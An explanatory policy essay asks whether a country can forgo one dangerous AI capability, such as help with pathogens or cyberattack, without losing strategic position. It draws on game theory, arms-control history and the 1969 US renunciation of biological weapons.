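# Can a country give up specific AI capabilities without losing strategic position?

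## What it means for a country to give up one AI capability

Selective abstention means that a country gives up one dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capability while competing in the rest of the field. The United States might decline to build models that can help make a pathogen but still try to lead in software and medicine. China might withhold from the public AI that can break into computer networks but still sell its other models around the world. A middle-sized country such as Canada might forbid its army to let machines choose human targets but still want the best AI for everything else. Whether any of them could do this without falling behind is partly a technical question, because a government cannot order AI capabilities one at a time, the way it orders missiles and submarines.

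Abstention means a country's decision, alone or by agreement, not to build, not to release or not to use a particular capability. Strategic position means a country's power, relative to its rivals, to deter attack, defend itself, bargain, and keep its economic and technical standing. A country can therefore improve its AI every year and still lose ground to a rival that improves faster. It can also give something up and lose nothing if its rivals give up the same thing. Separability means how far developers can remove or leave out one capability without weakening the others.

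Political leaders often talk about AI as a single race, which leaves no room for giving up one capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative of a race with China and quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If there is only one race, giving up any part of AI looks like slowing down. A government considering abstention has to think of AI as several contests, some of which it can leave while staying in the others. How accurate that view is depends largely on how separable AI capabilities are, and therefore on how a model acquires them.

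### How a model comes by its abilities

A general-purpose model is an AI model that learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program or a system that only reads X-rays. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a model into stages.

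Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other material from the internet. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights or parameters. The model learns chemistry, French and how to read computer code from the same data in a single run, and stores what it learns in the same set of weights, without anyone having to decide that it should learn each one.

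Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as radiology images, to make it better at one kind of work. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers can use this further training to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but the model may still be able to fulfil them.

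Finally, developers can increase what a model can do without another round of pretraining. They add software that lets it plan, browse the web and operate a computer, and they can let it spend more computing time on each problem. With the right tools, a model that could only describe how to break into a network may be able to break into one.

AI abilities tend to arrive together. A model that writes good code and understands how programs fail already has much of what it needs to find security holes in them. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made by the American company Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes it as a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The way researchers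 measure progress also suggests that abilities improve together. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score of general capability, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) use to rank models in *The Epoch Brief*. A single score would be of little use if the underlying abilities rose and fell independently.

AI capabilities don't all improve together, though. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged". In a study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopia. Most training data comes from Western sources, so the models probably did worse on Ethiopia because the data seldom covered it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by data filtering, which means removing material on a chosen subject before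 training. Researchers have tried this with biology. A body of facts is probably easier to leave out than a skill like programming, which nearly every customer wants.

A government could also wrongly believe that its developers had left a capability out. Test results depend heavily on the exact questions and how the tester words them, so Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a particular dangerous thing.

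### Where a country can stop

A country can give up an AI capability before its developers build it, before they release it, or before anyone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

Data filtering is one way of not building a capability. If developers remove texts on dangerous biology before pretraining, and the model cannot infer the missing knowledge from the rest, then nobody can steal the capability or release it through carelessness. Poor separability does the most harm when a country chooses not to build, because the country may lose useful abilities along with the dangerous one. The decision need not be permanent. Recovery time is how long a country that has abstained would need to acquire or regain the capability, and for AI it may be short. Developers can add knowledge to a finished model through fine-tuning or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.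 Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used distillation to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, though this requires a stronger model to copy from.

A developer can build a capability without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, under the name Project Glasswing, so that the software industry would have time to prepare. That was a company's choice, but governments have begun to make such choices too. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had started to determine which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. *AI's new gatekeepers*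 (Li, 2026) describes both the American and Chinese governments as wanting a say in when frontier models come out, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted.

Whether a country can reverse its choice depends largely on how a capability is released. A company that lets customers use a model over the internet can cut them off again. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and developers lose control of them once they are published, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A country can stop withholding a capability at any time, but it can't take back weights that it has let its companies publish. To a rival, however, withholding a capability hardly looks like giving it up, because the state can still use it in secret and outsiders know little about the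 systems that AI companies run only internally.

At the last point, the country has the capability and forbids certain uses of it. Several states, for example, have given assurances that they will keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Such a rule avoids the problem of separability because it restricts the model's operators and leaves the model intact. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it. They note that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch decision, and that automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. A government could also drop such a rule quickly. In general, a country that stops later gives up less, but its rivals can't count on its restraint as much.

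A country also has to choose the terms on which it gives up a capability. It can abstain alone, whatever others do, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. It can abstain on condition, for example by promising to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions as long as its rivals do the same. Or it can sign a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 to limit missile defences. A country that abstains alone needs no information about its rivals, only a judgement that it can do without the capability even if they keep it. A conditional promise needs verification, a way to check that the other side is keeping its commitment. So does a treaty, unless the parties are content to trust each other. Treaties take longer to make, but they put the terms in writing and are harder to leave. By September 2026, the United States and China had agreed only on a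 channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026).

### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies make the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on December 3 using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The size of the gap depends on the measure. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis score, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The gap looked wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7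 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put that month's leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry made that comparison before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. All these figures describe public models, and Raschka cautions that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A large data centre that Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Washington is trying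 to widen the gap. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the US government was tightening Chinese developers' access to chips and American models.

If the lag in models holds, within three to seven months anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's best public American ones. An American decision to withhold a capability would then delay its spread by months, unless Chinese developers withheld it too.

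### Countries that buy

Most countries are not competing to build leading AI systems. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Dror Poleg found in August 2026 that the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies or institutes in France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland make their own general-purpose models, but with a small fraction of that computing power.

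A country that looks well placed in the AI supply chain may control little of it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one activity takes place in the country. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four activities, including chip assembly and testing, take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give the government control.

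A country that buys its AI models fully controls only the last of the three points at which a country can abstain, which is use. It gives up little by promising not to build a capability that it could not have built soon, and the seller and the seller's government decide what to release. The buyer can, however, forbid its own police, army or companies to use a purchased model for a given purpose. This does not weaken its position in the competition to build models, which it had not entered, but it can lose ground to neighbours that buy the same model and use it without such a ban. The ban also does not protect the country from anyone abroad who uses the capability against it.

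A country that buys its AI from abroad also depends on decisions made there for access to the capabilities it has not given up. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over national security concerns, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that some "trusted" American firms got Mythos back first. A few days later the Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unsettled whether the administration's unpublished rules for frontier models would stop companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.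 The Commerce Department also restricts chip exports, and in November it began to require licences for sales of AI chips to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Buyers can run open-weight models without depending on the seller. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it promised to publish the weights, which would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). No foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on the buyer's own machines. But the buyer also gets whatever abilities the developer left in the model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. A country that renounced cyberattack but ran GLM-5.3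 in its ministries would still have the capability, and only its own rules would keep officials from using it.

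## When giving up a capability is safe: the strategic logic

Whether a country loses strategic position by abstaining from a capability depends partly on its rivals, who face the same choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this. The simplest useful model has two countries and one capability, which each country either holds or abstains from.

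### Two countries, one capability

Holding the capability harms a country by an amount d, which covers accidents, the risk that the capability spreads to terrorists or other states, and the reaction of neighbours who feel threatened and arm themselves. A country that holds the capability while its rival abstains gains an advantage, a. A country that abstains while its rival holds it suffers a loss, l. These can differ because a weapon that is of little use for winning a war can still do terrible damage to a country that has no way to respond to it. If both countries hold the capability, their advantages cancel out and each is left with the harm d. If both abstain, nothing changes, so the result is 0. The table gives the results for one country, and the rival's results mirror them.

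| | Rival abstains | Rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| Country abstains | 0 | −l |
| Country holds | a − d | −d |

If the rival abstains, the country gets 0 by abstaining and a − d by holding the capability, so it should abstain when d is greater than a. If the rival holds the capability, the country gets −l by abstaining and −d by holding it too, so it should abstain when d is greater than l.

When d is greater than both a and l, abstaining is better whatever the rival does, so the country needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. The United States made roughly this judgement about biological weapons in 1969. If the rival holds the capability, a country that abstains still loses l, but it would lose more by acquiring the capability too.

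When l > d > a, the country wants to abstain if it is sure that its rival will, and to hold the capability if it is not. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares this situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will eat well if everyone stays at his post to trap a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may still chase a rabbit because he suspects that someone else is about to.

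When d is smaller than both a and l, the countries race. Each holds the capability whatever the other does, so each ends up with −d although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance alone doesn't help, because even a country certain that its rival would abstain would do better by taking the advantage.

When a is greater than d and d is greater than l, one country holds the capability and the other abstains. Each would like to be the only holder, but once its rival has the capability, catching up costs more than it is worth. The first country to develop it can therefore expect to remain the only holder.

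Governments have reasoned this way without the algebra. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money without improving its position. The memorandum favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, the one outcome that could have made restraint attractive.

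A pathogen that escapes from a rival's laboratory can kill people in a country that never made one. Suppose that a country suffers an extra harm, e, whenever its rival holds the capability. This doesn't change either comparison, because the country suffers e whether or not it abstains itself. But in a race each country now loses d + e instead of d, so an agreement is worth more. Shared danger is therefore a better reason to negotiate than to abstain alone. Root (2026) similarly suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation.

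Much of the disagreement about whether AI rivals can restrain themselves is over how large d is compared with a. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They think racing would make a great-power war and a loss of control over AI more likely, so even the states that most want to win have reason to cooperate. People who expect a race give more weight to the prize. The prize also affects the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

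### When other abilities go too

The analysis so far has assumed that a country loses nothing by abstaining except protection from a rival. That assumption is unlikely to hold for general-purpose AI, because the dangerous ability is in the same weights as the useful ones. Let s be the value of the other abilities that a country loses by abstaining. The country loses s whether or not its rival abstains, so it should abstain regardless of what its rival does only if d is greater than both a + s and l + s.

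For illustration, let d = 5, a = 2 and l = 3. Nobody has measured these quantities for any AI capability.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | s = 0 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | −s | 0 | −4 |
| It alone holds | a − d | −3 | −3 |
| It alone abstains | −l − s | −3 | −7 |
| Both hold | −d | −5 | −5 |

When s is 0, abstaining is better whatever the rival does. It gives a country 0 rather than −3 if the rival abstains, and −3 rather than −5 if the rival holds the capability. When s is 4 and the danger, the advantage and the vulnerability are unchanged, holding is better whatever the rival does. It gives −3 rather than −4 if the rival abstains, and −5 rather than −7 if the rival holds the capability. Both countries therefore hold it and get −5 each, although both would prefer the −4 they would get by abstaining together.

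With these numbers, abstaining is safe if s is below 2. Between 2 and 3, a country should abstain only if it is assured that its rival will too. Above 3, the countries race. Above 5, they no longer want a mutual halt, because they value the abilities they would lose more than avoiding the danger.

Older technologies pose the same difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states want to limit the military ones without losing valuable civilian ones. In AI, s is probably smaller for dangerous biology than for cyberattack.

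### Substitutes and recovery time

A country can reduce what it would lose by giving up a capability if it first makes sure it has another way of doing the same job. A state with nuclear weapons, for example, can threaten to answer a chemical attack without owning any chemical weapons.

Giving up a capability can also be safe if the country could acquire it quickly. Japan is the usual example. It has no nuclear weapons, but it has reactors, the technology to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, a large stock of separated plutonium and its own space rockets. It could probably build a bomb much sooner than a country starting from nothing, and its neighbours know that. But Japan also relies on the American promise to defend it, which substitutes for having its own weapons, so its restraint does not show whether a short recovery time would be enough by itself. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford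 and Trager, 2022) quotes a 2004 United Nations report which found that at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at relatively short notice.

Jervis explains why a low l matters so much. A country that can survive being cheated doesn't have to choose at the same moment as its rival, so it can wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could safely let an aggressor show his intentions before it responded. Austria, with strong powers all around it, could not, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb also argued that their country could wait, since it would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a time.

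Roughly, l is the harm that a rival's monopoly does each month, multiplied by the number of months it lasts. The monopoly lasts until the abstaining country notices it and catches up. For an AI capability that somebody will publish, open-weight models now limit that time to months. But even a short recovery time is too long if the capability could decide a war within hours. The country also has to keep the people and equipment it needs to catch up, or its recovery time will lengthen unintentionally.

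A short recovery time has a drawback too. If both countries can acquire the capability quickly, each can also cheat quickly.

### Telling attack from defence

Part of d is the harm a country suffers from being feared, and other countries' fear depends on whether they can tell what a capability is for. Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He asked whether the weapons of a given period favoured attack or defence, and whether an observer could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

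If attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, even a peaceful country has to arm like an aggressor. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled this, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, the dilemma is milder, and he thought most of history had been like that. If attack is easier but the weapons are distinguishable, peaceful countries at least get a warning when a rival starts buying offensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons are distinguishable, countries can protect themselves without alarming anybody.

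The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons matters because a country might give up the offensive ones and keep the defensive ones. It would then lose less by abstaining alone, and a rival that armed for attack would have to do so visibly.

Diplomats have long doubted that anyone can separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its army, though such missiles look purely defensive. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied to the doubters of his day that some weapons clearly fall on each side of the line even if the line is blurred. Most of the governments at the interwar talks could agree that heavy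 tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Jervis sides mainly with Simon. Software is harder to classify than artillery was, because the same description of a security flaw can help a programmer repair it or a spy exploit it.

### Checking on a rival

If countries in a race chose only once, a promise to abstain would be worthless. But they usually choose repeatedly over years, and each can respond to what the other does. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble the stag hunt.

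Suppose a country that breaks an agreement is the only one with the capability for a fraction f of the period that matters, until its rival notices and catches up. Cheating is then worth fa − d and keeping the agreement is worth −s, so the agreement holds if fa < d − s. In the example with s = 4, this means f < 1/2, so the agreement survives if each country can detect and match a violation before half the period has passed. A short recovery time helps the victim only once it has noticed the violation.

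Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that cheating is hard to detect because inspections can also reveal information that the inspecting state could exploit. They regard fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the scarcity of agreements, as incomplete, since a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their mathematical model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned by attacking or arming. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely grant, there is no deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

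Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

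The trade-off also helps explain which weapons states have managed to limit. Between the wars, the great powers capped the size and number of large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them. Limits on aircraft and armies needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how little it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them either. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor outside a factory that could identify a forbidden missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

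AI is much less like a warship. Coe and Vaynman expect that capabilities such as cyberweapons, which a state can build quickly and which resemble civilian technology, will need the closest monitoring. Inspections may be less risky for AI in one respect, because private companies run most of the large AI data centres, and Coe and Vaynman think inspecting civilian firms' sites is less risky than inspecting military bases. But those companies also have secrets that their competitors would like to see.

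### When arms control has worked

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reviews past attempts to limit weapons and concludes that success depends on desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, meaning its cruelty, indiscriminate effects or tendency to destabilise. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they are uniquely useful. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it and check on one another, and how many must agree.

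In the two-country model, a and l represent military value, and d includes horribleness. The model leaves out clarity and the ability to comply because it assumes that "abstain" has one meaning and that a government can carry it out. Both assumptions have failed in practice. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules allowing some uses, and that fear of retaliation does more than legal force to keep states following a rule.

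They expect AI to be difficult to limit, because many countries would have to agree and a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest limiting things outsiders can see or count, such as armed drones below a certain size or the specialised chips needed to train the largest models.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leading country might also make abstention more attractive to a rival by sharing other technology. *The IAEA Solution* models this bargain between two states doing AI research. Each discovery brings a benefit but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first to reach a transformative breakthrough gains a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the deal, both resume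 racing.

When the prize is large and ordinary advances are also fairly valuable, the bargain holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing succeeds, because the gap widens until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard expects this. The bargain can hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, because for some parameter values the laggard still gains nothing by cheating.

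Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received a promise of civil nuclear technology, and only nine countries have the bomb today. In the two-country model, civil nuclear power is part of s, and the treaty reduces what a country gives up by abstaining. But the evidence is mixed. Some historians deny that Washington meant the treaty as a trade. Some studies have also found that states that received civil assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, which is plausible because the assistance also shortens recovery time.

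The bargain would be harder to copy with AI. A leader can supply a power reactor without supplying a bomb, but a general-purpose model's useful and dangerous abilities come together. The leader could instead let the laggard use its models over the internet, but the laggard would then have to trust the leader not to cut off access.

### The trouble with remembered successes

Historians and diplomats tend to study the agreements that states reached, and states reach agreement where it is easy. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. Major powers met to discuss arms control more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938, and their rules on submarines and bombing failed in wartime. The United States and the Soviet Union signed relatively few agreements during what Coe and Vaynman call the most expensive arms race in history.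 Famous successes will therefore include many capabilities with a low a and l, and may tell us little about a capability that governments badly want.

Motives are another problem. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and advantage at once. A government may have accepted a limit because it expected the limit to hurt its rival more. The agreement would still be a success, but poor evidence that countries will make sacrifices for safety.

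The historical record also leaves out some successes, because a country that never starts a programme signs no agreement and leaves few documents. Lamberth and Scharre mention the restraint that the superpowers showed over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War without any formal agreement. A fair historical comparison has to include both the capabilities that governments gave up and those they considered giving up but kept, and assess what each was worth at the time.

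### Rivals who differ, and governments that disagree

The model assumes two identical countries, but real rivals differ. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to change the existing order and so do not want stability as the United States understands it. If he is right and the rival cares much less about the danger, d might be 5 for one country and 1 for the other, with a = 2 and l = 3 still the same for both and s = 0. The second country will then hold the capability whatever the first does. The first should still abstain, but it now gets −3 instead of 0. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find a similar result in their model of a race to superintelligence, where a leader that fears catastrophe pauses while a laggard races to overtake it.

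Agreement may still be possible. Trachtenberg's argument is strongest where a deal depends on trust. Coe and Vaynman point out that with enough monitoring, it doesn't matter whether a state wants to overturn the existing order, because the other side would catch any cheating at once and respond.

Treating each state as one rational player is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, noting that an American president has to win elections as well as deter a rival. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors, that arms makers lobby for arms, and that governments act on how vulnerable they feel, which may be very different from how vulnerable they are. Ministries also disagree with each other. In the 1980s the Soviet military resisted missile inspections on grounds of secrecy, until the political leadership decided that the generals were mostly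 hiding waste and incompetence. With AI, private companies build most of these capabilities. A company collects the profit from a dangerous capability but bears only part of d, so it may want to keep building something its country would be better off without.

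## The United States gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. The country had made such weapons since the Second World War, so it had to destroy an existing capability. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned the weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. For about twenty years the United States abstained while its main rival did not, which is the outcome a government considering abstention fears most.

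### The programme and its size

The army did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was advising the government's arms control agency, visited Fort Detrick in 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he recalls a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. A colonel showing him round said it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores. Meselson asked why the army wanted them, and the colonel replied they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

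The stock was small by weight. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, cites an inventory that included 220 pounds of anthrax. But the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, wrote in an October 1969 summary that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. The arsenal also held agents meant to make people ill without killing them and agents meant to ruin harvests. All the agents decayed in storage. Replacing the wheat rust, a fungus that attacks wheat, took 16 tons and $800,000 a year.

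Research cost about $20 million a year, and some of it used human subjects. Wampler quotes an account of vaccinated soldiers, all Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, who sat strapped to chairs in Utah while a mist of Q fever germs blew over them. In other tests, the army dropped light bulbs full of imitation agents in the New York subway.

### The review of 1969

Public criticism of these programmes was growing, largely because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected more criticism, and in April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of both chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger ordered one in May. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons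 Convention* records that the Defense Department was slow to send its contribution and that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

The National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had no clearly defined military use. They were hard to control, and their effects were unpredictable. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, his testimony to a Senate committee that April, Meselson testified that people's bodies respond to a germ far less uniformly than to heat, blast or radiation. An attack meant to kill might kill hardly anyone, and one meant only to make people ill might kill many. Victims would not fall ill for days, so the weapons were of little use on a battlefield. Military planners preferred diseases that do not pass from person to person, but Meselson warned that a germ spread unnaturally, as a weapon, might change and become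 contagious.

The United States also had a substitute in its nuclear weapons. Senator William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, asked whether the Soviet Union might destroy the country by exploding enough anthrax over its cities. Meselson answered that this would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear attack. Germs don't damage missiles, so the survivors could still fire all of them. The same reasoning applied to an American germ attack on the Soviet Union. The Council's staff added that answering a biological attack with another would take too long, and that biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

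The agencies considered four programmes: a full arsenal, an arsenal of incapacitating agents, research on both attack and defence, and research on defence alone. All except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured the last. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the generals had long said that the country needed these weapons to match the Soviet Union. Laird, their civilian superior, disagreed.

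After the same review, the United States kept its chemical weapons and renounced only their first use. The government thought they might help in a war, whereas it considered biological weapons useless. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents, and the Council's staff thought that the Soviet Union was better equipped for chemical war in Europe. Nerve gas is useful in battle because it acts quickly and over a limited area. An army that can answer gas with gas also forces its enemy to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, but the government did not accept that argument for giving up chemical weapons.

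### A cheap weapon for poorer countries

Meselson's main argument was that American research would teach other countries how to make cheap strategic weapons. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it was not in its interest to perfect a cheap way to kill a city. He told Statecraft that the ideal was to keep strategic weapons "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us." In the Senate he said that germ weapons had advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. He had already made the case in 1966, when *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported his warning that chemical and biological weapons would become cheap once somebody had done the pioneering work. The Crimson's reporter added that even if the United States kept its methods secret, knowing that a cheap method existed would encourage others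 to look for one.

In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suggests that Nixon's presentation of the decision may have reflected American planners' fear that biological weapons could become a "poor man's atomic bomb" and offset their nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, but by giving them up, Nixon could misleadingly signal that they were not worth having.

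Tucker's suggestion makes the official reasons harder to accept. If the trials were as successful as he says, the United States gave up a weapon that worked. But even an effective weapon can add nothing for a country that can already destroy the same cities with nuclear missiles. Both accounts imply that the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, and that a state without nuclear weapons would have lost more.

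### The announcement, and the problem of toxins

The National Security Council met on November 18, 1969, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he gave as his reason the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics. The United States would never use them, even in retaliation. It would limit its research to defence, such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks. He also supported a British draft of a treaty banning biological warfare, which until then only Canada had backed. In the written version, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he promised that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise, because its intelligence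 agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

Nixon also wanted the credit. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved such a thing.

The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Botulinum, for example, comes from a bacterium, but it is a chemical and can't reproduce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Laird would have allowed toxins that chemists made in a laboratory, though the country did not yet know how to do this. Kissinger recommended Laird's position, and Meselson wrote Kissinger a paper arguing against it.

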